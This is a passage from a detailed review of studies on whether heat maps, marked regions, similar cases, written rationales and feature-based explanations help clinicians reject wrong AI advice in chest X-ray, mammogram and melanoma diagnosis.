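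| Standard scores and heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased scores | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased scores and heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

When the scores were biased, clinicians with heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than clinicians without them (the table's figures give 2.2 because of rounding). The difference was not statistically significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2).

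Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps "did not mitigate" the harm, which is a little stronger than the interval supports. Clinicians with heat maps were clearly still less accurate than clinicians without AI, so the heat maps did not fully restore accuracy. But they could have recovered up to 7 of the 11 points lost, a worthwhile gain, or made accuracy slightly worse.

The heat maps may not have helped with the standard model either. Accuracy was 1.5 points higher with them, but each group's interval includes the other group's estimate, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

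Whether such a system does more good than harm depends on what share of patients are in the group it is biased against. Taking the estimates at face value, scores alone would lower clinicians' overall accuracy if that share exceeded about 20%, because a 2.9-point gain for 80% of patients roughly cancels an 11.3-point loss for the other 20%. With heat maps, the threshold would be about 33%. A hospital with many patients over 80 could exceed either threshold, although the wide intervals make both very approximate.

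These results do not directly measure whether clinicians relied on the AI correctly, because the standard model made mistakes and the biased model could be right, since some patients over 80 do have pneumonia. The trial's closest evidence on correct reliance is its finding on specificity. According to The Hospitalist, biased scores lowered accuracy mainly because clinicians diagnosed diseases that patients did not have, and heat maps did little to prevent this.

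### How Grad-CAM draws a heat map

Perhaps the heat maps poorly reflected what the models were doing. The trial used Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed for convolutional neural networks in *Grad-CAM* (2016). These networks pass an image through successive layers of filters. Each filter in the last of these layers responds to a visual pattern and produces a small grid of numbers showing how strongly that pattern appears in each part of the image. The rest of the network turns these grids into a score for each possible answer.

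To explain a pneumonia score, Grad-CAM first calculates how much the score would change if each number in each grid rose slightly. It averages these effects over each grid, which gives every pattern a single weight. If *y* is the score, *A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>* is the number in row *i* and column *j* of the grid for pattern *k*, and *Z* is the number of cells in a grid, the weight is:

*α<sub>k</sub>* = (1/*Z*) Σ<sub>*i,j*</sub> ∂*y*/∂*A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>*

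It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and replaces negative totals with zero:

*L<sub>ij</sub>* = max(0, Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *α<sub>k</sub>* *A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>*)

The software stretches the resulting grid to the size of the image and colours it.

Suppose a network has only two patterns, with weights of 2 and −1. In one cell, the patterns have strengths of 3 and 1, so the total is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and the cell is bright. In another cell, the strengths are 0 and 4. The total is −4, which becomes zero, so the cell stays blank. The second cell counted against pneumonia, but it looks the same as a cell where neither pattern is present.

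Because the patterns are added together, a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's label, but not why. A real network has many more patterns, and their sum doesn't show which of them made a cell bright. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, a network labels a photograph "tiger cat". The map locates the cat but does not make clear why the network chose that label.

The maps are also coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues discuss, the grid has 14 rows and 14 columns. On a chest X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell would be 2.5 centimetres across, wide enough to contain both a rib and the lung behind it.

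### Tests of faithfulness

A heat map can look convincing without reflecting the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) using an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture. The detector uses no trained model, yet its output looked strikingly similar to that of some popular heat-map methods.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the heat maps before and after. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change substantially. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, this network could only guess. If its heat maps resembled those of a properly trained network, the maps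 could not be showing how images relate to their labels. The researchers compare such a result to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random and finding that the explanations stay the same.

Grad-CAM and maps based on the plain effect of each pixel passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which produces sharper pictures, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. With some other methods, the network's weights affected whether a region counted for or against the answer, but the maps still showed the outline of the object. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken a useless network's maps for real explanations.

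*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticized these tests, finding that their results depend on the task and the images. Guided Backpropagation passed a version that used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the "correct" heat map would be. Passing is therefore a minimum requirement, which establishes that a map depends on the model but not that it describes the model accurately.

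Results were less encouraging for medical images. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight saliency-map methods, and each failed at least one of the paper's criteria. Five failed the random-weights test on one set of images, and two failed it on another. Most were also less repeatable and reproducible than networks trained specifically to locate abnormalities. The paper recommends using such networks to show where an abnormality is.

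Researchers often test location separately, by comparing the heat map with an outline drawn by an expert. One measure is how often the brightest point falls inside the outline. Another divides the area that the map and the outline share by the total area they cover. If a map highlights 40 square centimetres, the abnormality covers 20 and they share 15, the result is 15/45, or 0.33. Grad-CAM was far from precise even on ordinary photographs. When Selvaraju and colleagues used it to draw boxes around objects, the label was wrong for 30% of images, and either the label or the box was wrong for 57%.

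A good location score is not evidence that a heat map is faithful to the model. The age-predicting model's map highlights bones, as a faithful map of that model should, so it would do badly on a location test for pneumonia. A map that always highlighted the lungs would score better but hide the model's reliance on bones.

Unfaithful heat maps are unlikely to explain the hospital trial's result. Grad-CAM had passed the basic tests, and in the published examples it highlighted lungs for the pneumonia model and bones for the age model. At least in cases like these, the heat maps gave clinicians a usable warning.

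### Why the warning did not work

To benefit from the heat map that highlighted bones, a clinician had to understand that the bright areas had raised the score and recognise that bones don't show pneumonia. They then had to conclude that the score added nothing to what they knew, and diagnose the patient without it. In the University of Michigan's article, Jabbour describes the first difficulty: "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

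Part of the failure is probably because heat maps show where a model found evidence but not why it counted as evidence. The maps didn't identify age or bone density as factors. The ribs and collarbones also overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a clinician could have thought a coarse bright patch over them referred to the lung behind. But these limitations explain less here than they would for most wrong advice, where the highlighted region is at least plausible, because a highlighted vertebra can't be interpreted as a sign of pneumonia.

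Even a clinician who worked out that the model was reacting to age might not have dismissed the score, because pneumonia is more common in older people. The mistake would be to count age twice, once from the patient's details and again through the model.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and that only 31.6% had used a clinical decision support tool. Someone who does not expect systematic faults may treat a strange heat map as a display quirk, or assume the model has found something doctors cannot see.

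*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment by the same group, allows a rough check of this reason. It asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, and showed them scores from a similar model but no heat maps. Wrong scores lowered accuracy by 12 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice and by 9 points among those who had. So experience may help a little, but experienced clinicians were still misled. The comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. Physicians' accuracy fell by 10 points, compared with 18 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

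Rejecting the advice is also risky because it leaves the clinician with a difficult case and no help, and participants in the 2023 trial were wrong 27% of the time on their own. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people checked an AI's answers to mazes more carefully when checking saved them effort or earned them money. A heat map over the bones saves no effort because it doesn't help identify what is wrong with the patient. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, Rohan Khera and colleagues expect the time pressure of real clinical work to make such errors worse.

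The later experiment suggests that clinicians could have done better if they had put the wrong scores aside. Some participants saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that the researchers knew to be wrong, along with a few that were right. The results for these predictions were:

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
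| Unneeded treatments given, as a share of decisions where none was needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments omitted, as a share of decisions where one was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores removed almost all the extra unneeded treatments. These treatments correspond to the main error in the 2023 trial, where biased scores led clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have. The clinicians could evidently avoid this error without new information or tests, so the difficulty of making a fresh diagnosis can't fully explain it. They may have been unwilling to make the effort while a score was available, or unable to ignore a score they had already seen.

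But the message made clinicians omit needed treatments about as often as the wrong scores did. Overall accuracy recovered only 5 of the 12 points it had lost, although the remaining gap was not statistically significant. This is discouraging for heat maps, because even a map that led clinicians to reject every wrong score would leave them in much the same position as those who saw the message, and they might omit needed treatments for the same reasons.

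### Better heat maps or better training

Defenders of explanations can reply that the trial tested an old technique on people who knew little about how to use it. Grad-CAM dates from 2016, and newer models can produce heat maps as part of their own calculations, without a separate technique. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tested a model of this type with Adebayo and colleagues' random-weights method. When the researchers randomised the weights, the maps changed greatly, and the researchers infer that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights, and the model classified general images, not medical ones.

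*MedicalPatchNet* applies a similar idea to chest X-rays. Its developers trained a model with built-in patch-by-patch explanations on 223,414 images from 64,540 patients and compared it with a conventional model explained by Grad-CAM and two related techniques. They measured how accurately the models classified images and how well the maps matched expert outlines. Neither measure shows whether a clinician who sees the map will reject a wrong answer.

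More faithful heat maps would probably not have changed much in the 2023 trial, since the maps it used already showed the fault. They could matter more in ordinary practice, where faults aren't designed to be obvious and an inaccurate map might hide them.

The case for training is more plausible. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may need more experience with explanations. The 226 participants who were shown heat maps had only six vignettes to get used to them, and three of those had biased scores. A clinician who had seen hundreds of maps from a sound pneumonia model might notice sooner when one highlighted the spine. The participants were also younger than average and worked on the wards, and other clinicians might understand the maps better.

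Some evidence suggests that people can learn about a model from heat maps. Selvaraju and colleagues found that untrained users could tell a stronger network from a weaker one using Guided Grad-CAM, even when both gave the same answers. But those users were comparing networks, whereas a clinician usually has one model and one patient. Guided Grad-CAM also later failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests. The hospital trial varied the bias and the heat maps but not the training, so it can't show how much training would help.

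Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that images may be a poor way to describe what a model is doing, and that text might work better. A sentence saying that a pneumonia score depended mainly on bone density would spare the clinician most of the inferences the heat map required. To write that sentence, the software would have to identify the feature the model used, but Grad-CAM calculates only the feature's location.

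## Marked regions, similar cases and written reasons on chest radiographs

Jabbour and colleagues suspected that text might explain a model better than a heat map. Two experiments published in 2024 compared other kinds of explanation on chest X-rays. In one, physicians saw either a box drawn on the image or a similar earlier case. In the other, doctors and medical students saw a heat map, a written rationale, both or neither. Both experiments included cases with wrong advice and reported accuracy separately for those cases.

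### Boxes and similar cases

*Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the first experiment, by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues. In 2022, 220 physicians in the United States each diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays, with advice from an assistant called ChestAId. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training.

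ChestAId was a simulated system whose advice radiologists had written beforehand. The researchers told participants that it performed about as well as experts. Each participant got correct advice in six cases and incorrect advice in two, chosen at random. The advice also came with a random confidence figure between 65% and 94%.

Participants read the patient's history and looked at the X-ray before the advice appeared. They could then accept, edit or reject it. Some participants always saw a box around the region that had supposedly led to the advice. The others saw an example X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. The researchers call the box a local explanation and the similar X-ray a global explanation.

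| | Box on the image | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Right final diagnosis when the advice was right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Right final diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes were 7.5 percentage points more accurate than those shown similar cases, a statistically significant difference. When the advice was wrong, they were 2.5 points less accurate, which could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for this second difference, calculated from the counts, runs from 11 points less accurate to 6 points more, and it should be wider because each physician gave several answers.

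If the AI is right three-quarters of the time, as ChestAId was, these figures imply a joint accuracy of 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with similar cases. Taken at face value, they imply that joint accuracy is higher with boxes than with similar cases for any AI that is right more than 25% of the time.

But the experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, and participants did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice. The results therefore don't show whether either explanation was better than none. The boxes may have helped, or the similar cases may have confused people.

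AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a 2023 experiment led by Susanne Gaube of Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. Internal and emergency medicine physicians read chest X-rays significantly better when the AI's advice came with marks on the image, while radiologists improved only slightly. All the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether the marks helped anyone catch a mistake.

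### What a box lets a physician check

The advantage of boxes came mostly from two of the eight cases. When the advice was right, 64% of physicians with a box correctly diagnosed a patient with a broken rib, compared with 46% of physicians with a similar case. For a patient with a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. In the other six cases, the difference was at most 9 percentage points.

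A broken rib is a good finding for clinicians to verify because, like a polyp, it is easy to overlook but fairly easy to recognise once someone points to it. A similar case, such as an X-ray of another patient's broken rib, doesn't show them which of this patient's ribs to look at.

A box around a suspected pneumonia is less useful. It shows the physician where to look, but a hazy patch of lung may be infection, fluid or collapsed tissue, and deciding which is most of the work of the diagnosis.

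A box can also mark the wrong place. One patient had a pneumothorax on the right side. With correct advice, 153 of 158 physicians diagnosed it. When the advice was pneumonia in the lower right lung, only 15 of 57 did, and the results with boxes and with similar cases were almost the same. A physician who looked only inside a box around the supposed pneumonia could have ruled out pneumonia and still missed the pneumothorax.

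Boxes should have been most useful for exposing mistakes on the one normal X-ray. When the advice was pneumonia in part of the left lung, a physician only had to notice that the box contained no pneumonia. Yet only 6 of the 28 physicians with a box gave the right diagnosis, compared with 11 of the 28 with a similar case. These numbers are too small to show that the box did harm, but they suggest that physicians were not using it to check the advice.

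Three radiologists had made all the explanations by hand, to resemble those of a very good system. When the confidence figure was high, they drew tighter boxes and chose more typical examples. The study also found that, when the AI's advice was right, boxes worked better than similar cases for non-radiologists only if the AI's confidence was high, and for radiologists only if it was low. Prinster and colleagues suggest that boxes shown with high confidence swayed non-radiologists, while radiologists were sceptical of similar cases shown with low confidence. But the physicians may equally have been responding to the quality of the boxes and examples, which changed along with the confidence figure.

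### Agreeing quickly

Prinster and colleagues also measured what they call "simple trust", or reliance without verification. They divided the degree to which a physician's final diagnosis agreed with the advice by the seconds the physician spent considering the advice. Someone who agrees fully after 10 seconds scores twice as high as someone who agrees fully after 20. Quick disagreement gives a large negative score, and a slow decision either way gives a score near zero.

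Simple trust was higher with boxes than with similar cases, including when the advice was wrong. The overall difference alone doesn't show that physicians with boxes checked less, because a box that made checking easier would also let them agree sooner, just as a drawn route lets someone confirm the answer to a maze sooner. But easier checking should also have made them reject wrong advice sooner, which would have lowered simple trust for that advice.

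Quick agreement with wrong advice is a warning sign, but weaker evidence of harm than a clear fall in accuracy would have been. Part of the increase may reflect physicians who would have accepted the wrong advice anyway and did so a few seconds earlier. Paul Yi, one of the study's senior authors, told RSNA that radiologists who use AI need to "stay mindful of our diagnostic patterns and training". That may be difficult, because the physicians did not seem to notice the effect. The type of explanation did not significantly change how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses.

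### Text, heat maps and both together

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) included the condition that the first experiment lacked. They recruited 85 medical students and doctors, mostly from the United Kingdom and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with only the AI's advice, 20 with the advice and a heat map, 20 with the advice and a written rationale, and 20 with all three.

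The advice named a single finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. Their accuracy on wrong advice is therefore the share of that advice they rejected.

These explanations came from a working model. Grad-CAM produced the heat maps, and a text generator trained on sentences from radiology reports produced the rationales, which described details such as a finding's location and severity. The researchers told participants that they were using four different AI systems, but all four used the same image classifier.

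Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

With text explanations, people agreed with the AI at a rate closer to the 70% of cases in which it was right, but they were no more accurate, because some of the additional agreement was with wrong advice.

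On average, participants ranked text alone as their favorite and heat maps alone last, below no explanation. They also guessed that the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

Adding a heat map reduced over-reliance on the text, and Kayser and colleagues suggest this was because people combined the two sources. If the text describes a shadow at the base of the right lung but the heat map highlights the left shoulder, the reader has a reason to doubt the advice. But the heat maps might also have made the system look incompetent, so that people agreed with it less whether it was right or wrong.

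There is some evidence for both. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, participants were 5.7 points less accurate with text and a heat map than with text alone. This is consistent with general suspicion, but suspicion can't explain everything, because the combination also produced the study's best results when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice.

### Accurate explanations of wrong advice

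Three experienced radiologists had scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained. These scores did not measure faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median score and named the four combinations:

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| AI advice right | Confusing | Convincing |

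In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, yet the radiologists rated its explanations highly. This can happen because an explanation may correctly describe a hazy area that bleeding could cause, even when the patient's haze has another cause. With text explanations like these, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with wrong advice than without an explanation.

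When explanations were revealing or convincing, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with both text and a heat map than with no explanation, 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone and 4.5 points more accurate than with a heat map alone. Confusing or misleading explanations lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when they were heat maps and by 3.9 points when they combined both forms, though the 3.9-point drop narrowly missed statistical significance. After a correction for the number of comparisons, some of the study's effects were no longer significant, but the benefit of combining text and heat maps in the revealing and convincing cases remained.

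These results support Fok and Weld's requirement that an explanation lead to a different conclusion when the advice is wrong. They also mean that a developer can make explanations more accurate without making them safer. If every rationale described the X-ray correctly, clinicians would probably accept more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

How much a hospital would gain depends on how often wrong advice comes with a visibly poor explanation. The experiment doesn't provide a realistic figure, because the researchers selected cases to include a wide range of explanation scores. They note that wrong advice generally came with much less correct information, which is encouraging. But they left out X-rays on which one radiologist saw a definite finding and another saw none. Clinicians have to judge those cases too, and may find it harder to recognise a poor explanation in them.

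### Comparing the two designs

| | Prinster and colleagues | Kayser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists | 85 doctors and medical students, no specialist radiologists |
| Cases per participant | 8 | 80 |
| Share of advice that was right | 75% | 70% |
| Source of the explanations | Radiologists | A trained model |
| Advice without an explanation | Not tested | 20 cases per participant |
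| Participant's task | Give a diagnosis | Judge whether one named finding is present |

The two experiments seem to conflict about marking regions on an image, but both results can be true because they compared the marks with different alternatives. In one, boxes encouraged quick agreement more than similar cases did. In the other, people were less likely to accept wrong advice when they saw heat maps than when they saw text.

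The marks also differed greatly. A radiologist who draws a box for a wrong diagnosis will probably put it somewhere sensible, so most of those boxes would be misleading in Kayser and colleagues' terms. Grad-CAM, by contrast, sometimes highlights places that make no sense. When participants in the second experiment correctly rejected advice, they rated less correct heat maps as more useful. So a bad heat map can be useful to a clinician if bad maps mainly accompany bad advice.

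The second experiment is better evidence on whether explanations help people catch errors, because it compared explanations with advice alone and showed each participant about 24 pieces of wrong advice instead of two. But it excluded radiologists, so the first experiment is better evidence about them.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Later work on chest X-rays has mostly examined the explanations themselves or asked clinicians what they thought of them. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (May 2025), one radiologist scored automatic explanations for 60 X-rays, 40 of them from patients with lung cancer. The explanations came from several methods, including Grad-CAM, and the radiologist gave most of them the lowest score, "fully clinically irrelevant". The highlighted areas were often in clear lung or outside the lungs.

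Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested on a large scale whether bad maps go with bad advice. They trained two models on X-rays from one American hospital and applied them to X-rays from that hospital, another American hospital and two in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models flagged were wrong. For each flag, the researchers measured how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest:

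*E* = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest occupies)

If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, *E* is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Heat spread evenly over the image gives a value of 1.

At the training hospital, *E* was almost useless for separating right flags from wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.48 and 0.52 for the two models. The models' confidence did better, at 0.65 and 0.66. In Hanoi, *E* reached 0.62 for one model, below the 0.69 for that model's confidence. Adding *E* to an error detector that already used confidence never meaningfully improved it, and made it worse for one model in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that looks like disease, so its heat map looks plausible too.

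For one of the two models, there is also a mathematical link between the heat map and the score. Before the software removes negative values, the numbers in the map add up to:

Σ<sub>*u,v*</sub> *M*(*u,v*) = *HW*(*z* − *b*)

Here *M*(*u,v*) is the map's value at one position, *H* and *W* are the map's numbers of rows and columns, *z* is the model's score for the finding, and *b* is a constant. A higher score therefore always means more total heat. Beyond the score, the map shows only where the heat is, and that location turned out to be a poor guide to whether the flag was right.

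This is strong evidence against a simple rule of trusting heat maps centred on the chest. It is weaker evidence about clinicians, because the study had no human readers, and clinicians can also check whether the highlighted patch contains a shadow of the right shape.

For *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate eight kinds of explanation. Participants preferred a box combined with a written report, which scored 4.18 out of 5 for understandability. Heat maps scored 2.73, below the 3.24 for no explanation. Each participant also saw one right and one wrong diagnosis with each kind, and about half trusted the wrong ones. Even with the box and report, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were false and 20% were partly false. The survey had too few cases of each kind to reliably rank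 the explanations by how many errors people miss with them, but it shows that people can like an explanation and still be misled.

In one of Wagner and Schlippe's illustrations, the AI diagnoses atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung, but the written report below the diagnosis doesn't mention atelectasis and describes a small pneumothorax. A reader who compares the two could see that at least one is wrong without looking at the X-ray, but would need the X-ray to tell which.

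Self-reports are a poor substitute for counting errors. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) gave radiologists either a list of predicted abnormalities or a language model's full reasoning. The radiologists mostly agreed that the AI's output made them more confident, and they wrote their reports faster. The researchers also asked them to rate whether the AI had biased them toward wrong conclusions, but radiologists might well not know when it had misled them.

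The most favourable recent result for heat maps comes from mammograms. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in Milan in which six radiologists read 200 examinations alone, then with AI advice, then with advice and Grad-CAM heat maps. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category. When radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them. When they saw it after an initial reading, they wrongly changed their minds in 33.9% of cases without heat maps and 17.2% with them.

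This large improvement suggests that the poor results on chest X-rays may not hold for every kind of image. But all six radiologists used the heat maps last, after two earlier rounds with the same examinations, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The altered advice may also have been unusually easy to catch. If the researchers changed only the recommendation, the heat map still reflected the model's original output and could conflict with the altered advice. If the model had made the mistake itself, its heat map would probably have been consistent with the wrong advice.

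## Melanoma explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Melanoma causes most deaths from skin cancer. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that names features dermatologists already use to recognise melanoma and outlines them on the image. A heat map would show clinicians only the location of what the system found.

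The system distinguishes melanomas from moles (nevi) in dermoscopic images, which are magnified pictures of the skin. Early melanomas look a lot like moles, so dermatologists miss some melanomas and remove some harmless moles.

### From features to a diagnosis

Chanda and colleagues began with a list of signs of melanoma, such as thick branching lines, grey patterns, and black dots near the edge of the lesion, and signs of a mole, such as a single pattern in a single colour. Fourteen dermatologists who knew the true diagnoses then recorded which features they saw, and where, in 3,611 images.

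The network learned to detect these features instead of learning the diagnosis directly. The system diagnoses melanoma if the network detects at least two melanoma features. Clinicians see the name of each feature, a note on whether the evidence for it is strong, and an outline around the part of the lesion that most influenced its detection.

The outlines come from Grad-CAM, but Chanda and colleagues trained the network to respond to the regions the dermatologists had marked. Training minimised the sum

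*L* = *L<sub>C</sub>* + 10*L<sub>A</sub>*

where *L<sub>C</sub>* measures errors in detecting the features. *L<sub>A</sub>* measures how poorly the Grad-CAM maps overlap with the dermatologists' outlines, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The average heat inside the lesion was 36 times the average outside it, compared with 4 times for an ordinary network of the same design. The system was also about as accurate as the ordinary network. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 81%, compared with 80%.

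The team used outlines instead of the usual coloured maps because its dermatologist advisers found that the colours hid the lesion. The advisers had to keep switching between the map and the original image.

### What a dermatologist can check

Suppose the system diagnoses melanoma because it detected black dots at the lower edge of a lesion and a grey pattern in the middle. A dermatologist can look at both places. If the dots are missing, only one melanoma feature remains, and by the system's own rule the diagnosis should be a mole. Checking the diagnosis this way is much closer to tracing a route through a maze than any check a heat map allows.

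But the features are only evidence of melanoma. A harmless mole can have two of them, in which case the dermatologist will confirm both and accept a wrong diagnosis.

Dermatologists also disagree about which features a lesion has. Chanda and colleagues compared pairs of feature lists using a score that runs from 0 for no shared features to 1 for identical lists. If one list has two features, the other has three and they share one, the score is 2 × 1/(2 + 3) = 0.4. Two clinicians looking at the same lesion scored 0.28 on average, and a clinician and the system scored 0.27. By this measure, the system agrees with clinicians about as much as they agree with each other. But because clinicians often disagree, a dermatologist who can't see a feature that the system lists has only weak evidence that it is absent.

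A diagnosis of a mole is harder to check than a diagnosis of melanoma. Nearly all the mole features imply that the lesion has no clear melanoma features, so the dermatologist has to search the whole lesion to confirm the diagnosis. The exception is "melanoma simulator", a mole that looks like a melanoma, which gives the dermatologist nothing specific to look for. It was the system's most common explanation for moles because one of the dermatologists who labelled the images had chosen it for most moles.

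### Three rounds with the same lesions

In the second half of 2022, 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists, tested the system. They diagnosed the same 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, in three rounds at least two weeks apart. The researchers did not tell them that the lesions were the same. In the first round, the clinicians worked without the system and also chose and marked the features they saw. In the second, they saw the system's diagnosis, and in the third, they saw both its diagnosis and its explanation.

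| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system, all cases | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the system when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis alone raised clinicians' accuracy by 6 points. The explanations added less than one point, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.34). With them, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 did not change.

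Clinicians agreed with the system significantly more often when they had explanations. When the system was wrong, their agreement rose by 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 10.9. The explanations may therefore have had no effect on over-reliance or increased it considerably, but they probably did not reduce it by much.

Clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses was 12% higher than in the second round, and their trust in the system's decisions was 18% higher. But their trust did not depend on how sure the system was, even though that information should have helped them work out which advice to doubt. Trust averaged 6.95 out of 10 when the system reported strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 when it did not.

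Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy tended to gain slightly more from the explanations, while those who rarely used it became less accurate. This makes sense, since people can only check for grey patterns or branching lines if they know what these look like. The correlation was weak, but it is a reason not to assume such explanations would help non-specialists. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment with primary care physicians and lay people in which explanations sometimes did harm.

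### Tracking the dermatologists' eyes

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a clearer benefit. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 lesions, half of them melanomas, with the system's diagnosis alone. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same lesions with explanations added. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

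Most participants worked at their own computers while a webcam tracked their eyes, and their accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0%. Another 25 wore a more precise eye tracker, and their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not statistically significant in such a small group.

The researchers counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one point, as a sign of mental effort:

| Average fixations per lesion | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
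|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the system | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed with the system | 19.6 | 22.7 |

People made about a sixth more eye fixations when they had the explanations, although they presumably spent some of the extra ones reading the explanation. The explanations therefore did not reduce how much people looked, whereas a route drawn through a large maze does.

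Dermatologists also looked more when they disagreed with the system. They may have been checking advice they doubted, or difficult lesions may have caused both the disagreement and the extra looking. When the system was wrong, the number of fixations did not differ significantly between the two rounds, so there is no sign that explanations made dermatologists look more closely at the cases where close looking mattered most.

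The agreement figures allow a rough estimate of how explanations affected dermatologists' acceptance of right and wrong advice, which the main results do not separate. In the 753 decisions with eye-tracking data, dermatologists agreed with the system 644 times without explanations and 658 times with them, an increase of 1.9 per 100 decisions. The number of correct decisions rises by one for each extra piece of right advice they accept and falls by one for each extra piece of wrong advice. For accuracy to rise by 2.8 per 100 while agreement rises by 1.9, they must have accepted about 2.3 more pieces of right advice and 0.5 fewer pieces of wrong advice per 100 decisions.

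Most of the gain probably came from accepting more correct advice, and very little from catching errors. This split is approximate because the accuracy figures include participants without usable eye-tracking data. The system scored 86.5% on the test set that supplied the images, so dermatologists with explanations probably still did worse than the system would have done alone.

### Why the results differ

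The two studies' results may be compatible. The P values imply rough 95% intervals for the gain from explanations of −1 to 3 points in the 2024 study and 0.6 to 5 points in the 2025 study, so a true gain of about 2 points would fit both.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, if it is real. The dermatologists in the 2025 study only had to give a diagnosis, whereas those in the earlier study also had to rate their confidence and trust. The newer system was more accurate, and it showed only the feature it was most confident about. The earlier explanations contained more features, which may have confused the dermatologists, and more of those features were probably wrong.

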